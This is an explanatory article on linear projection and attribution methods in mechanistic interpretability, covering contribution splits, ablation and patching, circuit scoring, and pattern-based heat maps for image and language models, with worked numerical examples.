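# Linear projection methods for tracing later-layer features to earlier neurons

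## How a later feature reads what earlier layers write

Linear projection methods trace the activity of a unit deep inside a neural network back to the earlier units that drive it. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. A researcher might find a neuron near the end of a language model that becomes active on the names of cities, and want to know which of perhaps hundreds of thousands of earlier neurons feed it. The search is manageable because a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs just before its nonlinear step, and that sum can be split into the contribution from each earlier unit. Projecting an earlier unit's output onto the direction the later unit responds to gives that contribution.

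Although the split is exact, the conclusions researchers draw from it often aren't, because a network also contains nonlinear steps and because a large term does not by itself show what would happen if the unit behind it were turned off. Work in this area therefore pairs the projection with an intervention, in which the researcher changes the earlier unit and measures the effect.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

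A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers. We can picture the list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. One common layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some papers call a feedforward network (FFN). In an MLP, a matrix of learned weights maps the incoming vector to a wider hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden number separately, and another matrix maps the result back. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer after the nonlinearity. In image networks, "neuron" can also mean a channel, which is one hidden unit repeated across the positions of the image.

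"Feature" is a looser term that refers to a direction in activation space, or a learned sparse unit, whose strength tracks some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers also train auxiliary models, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, whose units tend to be easier to interpret.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, alternate MLPs with attention layers. An MLP works on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes an attention weight for each available position, applies a linear function to the vector at each position, and takes the weighted sum of the results.

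Attention and MLP layers both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this as reading and writing, and the terms are still used. A neuron's read direction is the vector whose dot product with the incoming activations gives the neuron's input. Its write direction is the vector it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. The same description applies to attention heads, since the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add.

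An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Their write directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a later unit will pick up at least a little from many of them.

### One contribution per earlier unit

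Write x for the residual stream at the point where a later unit reads it. It equals the token's initial vector x₀ plus, for each earlier neuron i, its activation aᵢ times its write direction uᵢ. (A head's output enters as one more vector in the sum.) The later unit has read direction w and bias b, a constant that sets its threshold. Its input is then

input = w · x + b = w · x₀ + a₁(w · u₁) + a₂(w · u₂) + … + b

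The dot product distributes over the sum, so the second form holds exactly. The term aᵢ(w · uᵢ) is neuron i's contribution. The factor w · uᵢ is the connection weight, which many papers call a virtual weight.

In a two-dimensional example with three earlier neurons, the later feature has read direction (1, 2), bias −5 and a ReLU, and x₀ is zero.

| Neuron | Write direction | Activation | Connection weight | Contribution |
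|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | (2, −1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 7.5, and the bias lowers this to 2.5. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the feature fires at 2.5. C is the most active of the three neurons and writes by far the longest vector into the stream, but it contributes nothing to the feature because its write direction is perpendicular to the read direction.

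Removing A lowers the feature's activation from 2.5 to 1, a drop equal to A's contribution of 1.5. Removing B, which contributes 6, lowers the input to −3.5, so the ReLU returns zero and the activation drops by only 2.5.

The same split works at the end of a language model, where the model computes a logit (a raw score) for each possible next token by taking a dot product with that token's output direction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the split to measure how much each component adds directly to the predicted token's logit.

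A and B have the same connection weight and differ only in how active they are. Still, a researcher can compute connection weights once from the parameters, without any input, and they hold in every context. But a large connection weight may serve no purpose in the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a clear example from a one-layer transformer without normalisation. On the direct path from the input token "IN" to the output, the largest connection weight promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This is probably because the model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary and only 256 dimensions in its residual stream, so some write and read directions line up even though the model doesn't use the connection. A connection weight also describes only the residual stream between the write and the read. *Can Graph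 Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that it leaves out any nonlinear computation inside either component.

### Where the split stops being exact

The ReLU in the example is the mildest of the complications, but it can still make a linear estimate wrong. The usual way to predict the effect of switching B off without running the network again is to linearise, which means replacing a nonlinear step by its best linear approximation at one input. At the example's input the ReLU has slope 1, so the feature changes by 3 for each unit of B's activation, and the predicted drop from switching B from 2 to 0 is 6. The actual drop is 2.5. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this first-order estimate (the gradient of the quantity of interest times the change in activation) and also one that takes more computation, which averages the gradient over ten evenly spaced points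 between the two values. For B the averaged version gives 2.4, because at the lower values of B the feature is off and the gradient is zero. In their language models they found the simpler estimate accurate for most units, though it underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

Many current models have smoother nonlinearities than ReLU. The Llama models use SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a gate σ(x) between 0 and 1. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) freeze the gate, treating it as a constant equal to its value on the current input. At x = 1 the gate is 0.73, so the frozen version is the straight line 0.73x. This line gives the correct output at x = 1, but its slope is 0.73 when SiLU's slope there is 0.93. A frozen gate is therefore suited to dividing up the actual output, while a tangent is suited to predicting small changes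 because it has the correct slope. Arora and colleagues use the simplified model only to assign credit and run their final tests on the original model.

Normalisation is a less obvious problem and can be more serious. Most transformers divide the stream vector by a measure of its size before a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues showed that the rest of this step, such as subtracting the mean, can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the division cannot, because the divisor depends on the whole stream. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the input of a real MLP neuron as the sum of all contributions, divided by this scale, plus the bias.

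Because of that division, C affects the result even though its own contribution is exactly zero. The stream in the example is (11.5, −2), and its root mean square, the divisor in one common form of normalisation, is 8.25. Dividing by it reduces the summed contributions from 7.5 to 0.91. Without C, the stream is (3.5, 2) and its root mean square is 2.85, so the same 7.5 is reduced only to 2.63. C therefore reduces every other contribution to about a third of what it would otherwise be. Freezing the scale at 8.25 makes the accounting exact, with C contributing zero, but leaves out C's real effect on the scale. How much this matters in practice varies. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) left the scale out of one set of dot products in GPT-2 small, and report in *Interpretability in the Wild* that more careful approximations gave similar correlations.

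Attention weights also need to be frozen, because they depend on the input. A head's output is a sum over positions of an attention weight times a matrix V times the vector at that position, so once the weights are fixed, the head is linear and a researcher can pull a read direction back through it. If w is the direction that matters at the head's output, then w · (Vx) equals (Vᵀw) · x, so Vᵀw is the matching read direction at its input. The frozen account describes what the head copied but not why it attended where it did, which can hide half of a mechanism. For example, Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. An induction head depends on another head, one layer down, that supplies information about which token preceded which. This information enters through the attention weights, so freezing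 them removes the earlier head from the explanation.

The projection also doesn't credit a neuron for its indirect effects on the feature. Suppose a neuron D sits in a layer between C and the feature, reads along (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). C adds 8 to D's input, and D's output lies along the feature's read direction. The identity is still correct, but it attributes the effect to D and leaves C's contribution at zero. To recover C's part, a researcher has to linearise D as well and multiply along the path from C to D to the feature. Each extra layer adds more paths and another approximation.

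### Finding a direction when nobody has supplied one

An MLP neuron's read direction is a row of the weight matrix. For other targets, researchers have to find one or more read directions, and they commonly use two tools to do this.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activation vectors varies most. For example, the four vectors (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have an average of zero. Their variance is 4 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along the other diagonal, (1, −1), so PCA returns (1, 1) first, with 80 per cent of the total variance, and (1, −1) second. Keeping only the first direction projects the data onto a one-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to the vectors for input and output tokens and found that, in their larger models,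 these vectors occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) similarly breaks a matrix into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, ranked by how strongly the matrix stretches one into the other. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 0) and the input (1, −1) to (0, 2). Both inputs have length 1.41, so the strengths, or singular values, are 2.83 and 1.41. Applied to the matrix of connection weights between two layers, SVD finds the strongest channels from one to the other. If the matrix runs through an attention head, it can have no more channels than the head has dimensions, typically 64 or 128.

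Neither PCA nor SVD measures a direction's importance to a particular later feature. Suppose A and B stay constant across inputs while C varies between 0 and 8. PCA on the stream will return (2, −1) as the leading direction, but variation along it has no effect on the feature in the example. SVD of a weight matrix uses no data, so its leading direction may be one in which real activations never point.

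### Ablation and patching

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation and measuring what changes. The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose that A and C keep their values, and that B is 0 on half of the other inputs and 3 on the rest, for an average of 1.5.

| Method | B's replacement activation | Feature (originally 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | 1 |
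| Resample ablation | 0 or 3, from another input | 0 or 5.5, on average 2.75 |

B looks essential, moderately useful or slightly harmful, depending on the method. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes the methods in the last two rows. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations. The results differ here because a threshold lies between the activation and its effect.

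Zero is an arbitrary value for most units, and later layers may rely on a unit's usual level as a bias. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer mean and resample ablation to zero ablation. Both methods remove what varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant, so the choice of reference inputs determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and averaged activations over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name appeared twice while preserving the grammar.

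Mean ablation can put the model into a state that no real input produces, and it removes variation that the model may need for reasons unrelated to the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) accepts these faults after finding a stricter resampling test much harder to pass, and argues that they are tolerable. Papers still often leave the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out.

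Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter saves the output of one MLP from the Louvre run, substitutes it for the same MLP's output in the Colosseum run, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, a shift points to units that handle the landmark.

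Copying activations from the good run into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. If either of two units can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one of them won't reveal its role. Replacing only part of an activation can also produce a false positive by triggering a pathway that the model does not normally use.

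Ordinary patching changes the input to every later layer. To test B's direct contribution to the feature, a researcher needs to replace B's output only in the feature's input and leave it unchanged everywhere else. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this edge patching, and Wang and colleagues' path patching uses the same idea. Edge patching is the intervention that corresponds most closely to the identity, because it separates B's direct effect on the feature from its effects through intermediate units.

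### Scoring a set of units

Most studies end with a set of units, a circuit, that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, often the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(∅) for its value with every unit under study ablated, m(C) for its value with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(M∖C) for its value with the circuit itself ablated. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues then use

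faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so a lower number is better, which makes the name confusing.

If m is the feature's activation and we use zero ablation, then m(M) = 2.5 and m(∅) = 0 in the example. The circuit {B} has m({B}) = 6 − 5 = 1, so its faithfulness is 0.4, although B supplied 80 per cent of the summed contributions. Its completeness is 0 because A and C cannot bring the feature above its threshold without B. Adding A to the circuit raises faithfulness to 1.

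Wang and colleagues, who introduced the two criteria, defined completeness more strictly. In the form that *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applies, a researcher removes the same subset of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, compares the two, and repeats this for every subset. A circuit that passes the ratio test can still fail this one.

### The feature changed, but did the output?

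Intervening on an earlier unit can change the later feature without changing the model's output, or the output without the feature. Ablating C throughout the example network (without normalisation, and without D) leaves the feature at 2.5, but some other unit may read along (2, −1) and alter the output. Conversely, ablating B can change the feature substantially while the output hardly changes, because something else compensates. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the answer only after the researcher knocks out the heads that normally do it. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation found in *The Hydra Effect* at about 0.7 of the lost component's contribution.

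Knittel and Pfister asked both questions about the same attributions, in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with a more recent design. Their targets were all the MLP neurons in each model, and they used each neuron's input weights as its read direction. For each target, they ranked the earlier neurons and attention outputs by the variance of their contribution over a sample of text, which equals the squared connection weight times the variance of the normalised activation. They kept the top-ranked ones and the token embeddings, set everything else to its mean, and held the normalisation scale at its true value.

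For individual neurons, with only 5 per cent of the earlier units kept, the patched input still separated a neuron's active moments from its inactive ones with a score above 0.9 in most layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Keeping a random 25 per cent gave scores of only about 0.7 to 0.86. In three of the five models, ranking by connection weight alone did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the information about which inputs matter to a given neuron was already in the weights.

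They then applied all the selections at once, in every layer, and measured how well the model still predicted text. Small errors now fed into later layers and grew. As fewer inputs were kept, the tailored selections lost their advantage over a cruder one that kept the same most variable units for every target. This happened between 10 and 5 per cent of inputs in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15 per cent in the two larger ones, and between 25 and 15 per cent in Qwen. A selection that tracks most neurons well in isolation can therefore be too small to run the model on. Both experiments keep the selected inputs and average out the others. Neither averages out the selected inputs and keeps the rest, so they would miss a second, redundant set of inputs that could drive a neuron just as well.

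## The image patterns that drive a hidden neuron

In an image classifier, the first activation vector is the image itself. Pulling a hidden neuron's read direction back to the image gives one value per pixel, so we can view the result as a picture. Researchers have long disagreed about what this picture should show. It could show the weights that compute the neuron's value from the pixels, or the part of the image that varies with that value. A researcher could also start from a middle layer and keep only the activity that the network's final answer depends on. These directions can be very different, even for an image of two pixels.

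### One projection for each image

Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, pointed out that for any one image, we can delete every neuron that outputs zero, together with its connections, without changing anything else in the network. The neurons that remain, the active subnetwork, only apply linear maps with biases, and a chain of these multiplies out to a single one. If v is a hidden neuron's pre-activation, meaning its value before its own ReLU, then

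v = ŵ · x + b̂

for the image x. The switched weight vector ŵ and the switched bias b̂ depend on the image, because another image may switch other neurons on.

Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and the first layer has three neurons: H₁ = ReLU(p + q − 1), H₂ = ReLU(p − q) and H₃ = ReLU(q − p). A second-layer neuron has the pre-activation v = 2H₁ + H₂ − 3H₃ − 1.

| Image (p, q) | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | v | Active subnetwork |
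|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3p + q − 3 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 5p − q − 3 |

Both projections reproduce v exactly. The switched weights are (3, 1) for the first image and (5, −1) for the second, so brightening q raises v in the first image and lowers it in the second.

The switched weight vector is also the gradient of v with respect to the image, which standard software computes automatically. Using the gradient extends the method to smooth nonlinearities, where b̂ is the value that makes the tangent equal v at that image. In a ReLU network, the method holds fixed only which neurons are on.

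To draw a heat map, Szymanski and colleagues also had to divide the bias among the pixels. They found the point c closest to the image at which the projection is zero, and defined pixel j's contribution as ŵⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ). For the image (4, 1), c is (1, 0) and the contributions are 9 and 1. Substituting the formula for c simplifies each contribution to vŵⱼ²/‖ŵ‖², so a pixel's brightness affects its contribution only through v. The image (3.5, 2.5) has the same neurons on and the same v, so its contributions are also 9 and 1, although q is two and a half times as bright.

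Szymanski and colleagues found these heat maps uninformative for VGG16, a widely used image classifier, and concluded that they needed to look at groups of pixels. Their method, singular pattern analysis, builds a matrix in which each column holds the pixel contributions for one neuron in a layer. Applying SVD to this matrix gives the layer's strongest pixel patterns and how much of each pattern is in each neuron.

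The researchers checked the maps by comparing a small trained network with an untrained one on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A map that looks the same in both networks can't reflect anything the network learned. The plain pixel contributions and the strongest singular pattern were highly correlated between the two networks, probably because they mostly reproduce the image. The correlations for the second and third patterns were much lower, almost as low as the gradient's. The researchers did not remove a pattern from an image to see how the neuron responded.

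### Neurons that stay off

For the image (4, 1), H₃ is off, so the projection omits it. But v is 10 only because H₃ is off; if H₃ were on, v would be lower. Suppose we brighten q and leave p at 4. The projection predicts that v will rise by 1 for each unit of q, which is correct until q reaches 4. Then H₃ turns on and v starts to fall. At q = 7, v is back at 10, while the projection gives 16.

Szymanski and colleagues argue that most interpretability methods miss this half of the computation because they follow only the active neurons. Something in each image must be keeping the inactive neurons off. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an average of 48 per cent of VGG16's neurons were inactive. In their own small network, 83 per cent were inactive on handwritten digits and 81 per cent on CIFAR-10.

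An inactive neuron still has a pre-activation and therefore a switched projection. For H₃ at (4, 1), the projection is q − p, which equals −3, so p is keeping the neuron inactive. Szymanski and colleagues ran singular pattern analysis separately on a layer's active and inactive neurons, and the maps for the inactive ones showed finer detail in the images. They call the importance of these patterns a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is visual. The patterns also warrant caution because a neuron's column in the matrix grows with the size of its pre-activation. The neurons furthest below zero therefore dominate the result, although those just below zero are the most likely to turn on.

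### Weights that cancel noise

Switched weights describe how the neuron's value changes with each pixel, but they don't necessarily show what the neuron detects. Weights in purely linear models have the same limitation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described it for classifiers of brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warning that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

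Suppose one sensor records a signal of interest s plus a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d

with s and d independent. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two weights are equally large, yet the second sensor contains no trace of s. Its weight is there to subtract the heartbeat.

To find where the signal is, write y for the output and assume that the part of the input carrying y lies along some fixed vector a. The input is then ay plus a remainder. A good choice of a leaves nothing in the remainder that is correlated with y:

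cov(x − ay, y) = 0, so a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, y = s. The covariance of x₁ with y is cov(s + d, s) = var(s), and the covariance of x₂ with y is cov(d, s) = 0. Dividing both by var(s) gives a = (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call the vector a the activation pattern and the weights a filter. If s and d were correlated, the second entry would be nonzero, as it should be, because x₂ would then carry some information about s.

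The filter depends heavily on the distractor. If the second sensor recorded 2d, the weights would have to change to (1, −½), while the pattern would stay at (1, 0). In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using the second channel raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92, although that channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04. The pattern is again (1, 0).

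Researchers who decode brain activity still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and keeps only the absolute value of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

The weight on x₂ is still correct if the question is what drives the output. Replacing x₂ with its average of zero changes the output from s to s + d, so x₂ contributes −d. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a similar case, in which a "suppressor" is an input that improves a prediction without itself being related to the target. The pattern gives the suppressor no importance, but two tests that erase or shuffle inputs and measure how much performance drops do give it some. Researchers therefore need the weights to find which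 units drive a neuron, and the pattern to find what the neuron's activity indicates. Pictures of "what a neuron responds to" often don't distinguish between the two.

### From one linear neuron to a deep network

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) used the same two-channel example to test methods that explain image classifiers, and showed that several popular ones fail. Some reduce to the weights when the network is linear. Others multiply the weights by the input, which gives (s + d, −d). The distractor d cancels in the sum, but a heat map displays the two entries separately, so the distractor appears in both.

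Their alternative estimates a pattern for every neuron from training data. The formula above is enough for a linear neuron, but a ReLU complicates matters. Its output is zero whenever y is negative, so the weights only have to cancel the distractors that occur when y is positive, and these may differ from the rest. Kindermans and colleagues therefore fit one pattern to each case. For positive y it is

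a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w · (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

where E₊ is an average over only those inputs that make y positive, and E is an average over all inputs. The denominator sets the length so that w · a₊ = 1.

PatternNet runs an ordinary backward pass from the chosen output to the image, but replaces each neuron's weights w with a₊. The result is an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution instead replaces w with the entry-by-entry product of w and a₊, which gives a heat map of contributions. In the two-channel example this map is (s, 0), which doesn't include the heartbeat. Both methods keep each ReLU on or off as it was for the given image, as switched projections do.

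The distinction between a neuron's weights and its signal matters in a real network only if the noise has structure that the neuron could subtract. Otherwise, the best weights point along the signal. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG16. A good estimate of the signal leaves little information about the neuron's output in the rest of the input, so for each neuron they subtracted the estimate from the input and measured how well the best linear combination of the remainder could predict the output.

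Random directions removed almost no information. Using each neuron's weights as its pattern worked to some extent in the first layer, so the weights there do resemble the signal. In higher layers, the weights did little better than random directions. The fitted patterns removed much more information throughout the network, and the two-case version was best in the fully connected layers at the end. These results show that VGG16's neurons mostly have structured distractors to cancel. They are weaker evidence that the fitted patterns are correct, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by minimising this same leftover correlation, though they used separate images for fitting and testing.

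In a second experiment, which was closer to an intervention, the researchers divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total in the heat map, and replaced each in turn with its average colour. A better heat map should make the network's confidence in its original answer fall faster. PatternAttribution with two-case patterns produced by far the fastest fall. Simple linear patterns did worse than both the weights and weight times input, and beat only a random order, even though they had done about as well as the two-case patterns in nearly all the convolutional layers. Their good score on individual neurons therefore did not carry over to the whole network, and Knittel and Pfister later found much the same in language models.

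The replacement works less well when the network combines signals nonlinearly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images of block-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds. They give a small example with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is a distractor and the target depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 3, 2), which gives x₃ twice the credit of x₁ even though x₃ contains only the distractor.

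Their remedy, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the classifier around one image. It then computes a pattern for that linear model from the training data, giving most weight to examples close to the image. In the example, the result is proportional to (1, 3, 0). Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently did better than its competitors on XAI-TRIS. However, the benchmark counts only the pixels of the figures as correct, so a method scores lower if it reports a background pixel that the classifier actually uses to cancel noise. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near each image, so it works on coarse groups of pixels and adds a penalty to keep the fit stable.

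### Directions that matter to the output

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) looked for the directions in a hidden layer that affect the classifier's answer, which need not be the directions along which activations vary most. They traced the logit of one class, such as "basketball", back through a middle layer to the pixels.

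Researchers first insert an extra layer into the network. Let a be the activation vector at one position in the middle layer, with one entry per channel. The new layer multiplies a by Uᵀ and then by U, where U is a square matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The second step undoes the first, so the network's output stays the same. Between the two steps, the vector is expressed in new coordinates, and researchers can group the columns of U into blocks U₁, U₂ and so on, each spanning a subspace.

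An existing attribution method then gives each activation aⱼ a relevance Rⱼ, its share of the logit. Chormai and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit backwards from layer to layer and divides it among the inputs of each unit. Dividing Rⱼ by aⱼ gives one entry of what they call the context vector c. This plays the part of a read direction for the logit, valid for one image. If the attribution method is gradient times input, c is simply the gradient. The relevance of subspace k is

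Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

and the relevances of all the subspaces add up to the relevance of the whole layer. Continuing the backward pass from Rₖ alone produces a heat map for that subspace.

For principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), a single subspace U of d dimensions should capture as much relevance as possible:

maximise E[(Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I

The solution is the d leading eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ], where E is the average over images of the class. Replacing c with a gives PCA without subtracting the mean, so PRCA differs from it only in taking the network's response into account.

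The heartbeat example illustrates the difference. We can treat (x₁, x₂) as the middle layer and x₁ − x₂ as the logit. We assume that s is 1 in every image of the class and that d has mean 0 and variance 4.

| Method | Direction | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (1, 0.88) | Mainly the distractor, which varies most |
| Weights | (1, −1) | Whatever cancels the distractor |
| Pattern (over all classes, so that s varies) | (1, 0) | The signal |
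| PRCA | (1, −0.41) | Halfway between the weights and the pattern |

PRCA falls in the middle because, when c is the same for every image, its leading direction always bisects the angle between c and the average activation. Here the average activation lies along the pattern, so PRCA reduces the credit that a suppressor gets but does not remove it.

PRCA's direction also has an average relevance of 1.21 in the example, which exceeds the average logit of 1 and leaves −0.21 for the remaining direction. On average x₂ contributes nothing here, so this negative remainder is not a sign of inhibition in the network, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

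### Removing patches from the image

Chormai and colleagues tested the heat maps by patch-flipping, which is similar to Kindermans and colleagues' experiment. They removed 16-by-16 patches from most to least relevant, filled each gap by extending the surrounding image, and recorded the class score as they went. The area under the curve of these scores is low if the patches removed first were the ones the class score depended on. They used 50 ImageNet classes with two versions of VGG16 and the newer NFNet-F0, and seven scene classes from Places365 with ResNet18. For each class, they computed the directions from 10,000 activation vectors.

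The scores below are for heat maps that pass through a single direction, with LRP as the attribution method.

| Heat map through | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
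| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

On NFNet-F0, the direction of greatest variance scored worse than a random one, which is good evidence that variance is a poor guide to what a network uses. PRCA scored best among the single directions in all six combinations of network and attribution method, although its lead over PCA on ResNet18 is well within the error bars. It beat the heat map of the whole layer only for the two versions of VGG16 with LRP, and by just 0.07 for one of them. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the projection helps there by removing inhibitory signals that would otherwise hide mildly relevant features.

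The test removes patches from the image and then runs the network with all its directions intact. It therefore shows that one direction is enough to rank the patches well, but not that the network could classify images with the rest of the layer ablated. Erasing a suppressor, an input the network uses to cancel noise, can also lower the score, so we can't tell from a low score whether a patch contained the object or a suppressor.

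One direction usually mixes several visual elements. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several subspaces, four in the main tests, that are meant to have distinct roles. For each subspace, it takes the positive part of the relevance on each image and computes the root mean square over images, which favors subspaces that respond strongly to some images. It then averages the square roots of these values across subspaces and squares the result, which favors balance between subspaces. For example, two subspaces with values of 4 and 4 score 4, while values of 8 and 0 score 2. No formula gives the best U, so the method starts from a random one and improves it step by step.

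For "basketball", the four heat maps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A modified patch-flipping test used all four maps to select patches for removal. On VGG16, this lowered the score from 5.97 with a single map to 2.81 (lower is better). Four random subspaces reached 4.07, so much of the gain comes from simply dividing the layer. Taking the network's response into account also helped on VGG16, where a version of DRSA that used only the activations scored 3.20, but not on NFNet-F0, where both versions scored 1.96.

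VGG16 is known to use Chinese watermarks as evidence for the class "carton". The relevance of one of the four subspaces for that class separated images with the watermark from images without it with a score of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance. When Chormai and colleagues put watermarks on a quarter of the images from four similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. They then subtracted the subspace's relevance from the "carton" logit, but only the amount above the training average, because the subspace also contained evidence unrelated to watermarks. This recovered 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the network's last layer on marked images. The experiment tests the subspace more directly than patch-flipping does, because the correction works only if the subspace's relevance measures the watermark's influence on the answer.

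### Comparing the local maps themselves

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region the same neurons are on, so one linear map applies. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for features in these maps instead of in the activations. It summarises each map by its centroid, the sum of the gradients of all its outputs. For a part of a network with a single output, the centroid is the switched weight vector. With several outputs, it is the sum of their switched weight vectors, which can lose much of the information about the individual outputs. For example, two outputs with weights (3, 1) and (−3, −1) sum to zero.

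Centroids are appealing because they depend on what the network does next. To show this, Walker and colleagues coloured the images in a clothing data set and varied how closely the colour matched the type of garment. They then trained a linear classifier to read the colour from either the activations or the centroids of a small network. The classifier could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was random and useless for the task, but it could read it from the centroids only to the extent that the colour was useful.

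This is a helpful filter, but it can also remove real features. A centroid changes only when the local map changes, and a network without nonlinearities has the same map for every input, so its centroid would be constant even if the network relied completely on colour. Centroids reflect only a feature's influence on which neurons are on or, in smooth networks, on the neurons' slopes.

Walker and colleagues also used centroids to search for individual neurons in GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. Clement and Joseph had patched the neurons in layer 31 one at a time and found that neuron 892 is responsible for predicting the word "an". Walker and colleagues gave the model a prompt that ends with someone picking fruit from an apple tree. They scored each neuron in that layer's MLP by how much the MLP's centroid changed when they manipulated the neuron, relative to the centroid's length,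 and averaged this over 256 points in a neighbourhood of the actual input. Neuron 892 ranked at the 99.8th percentile, and its rank was stable when they changed the size of the neighbourhood.

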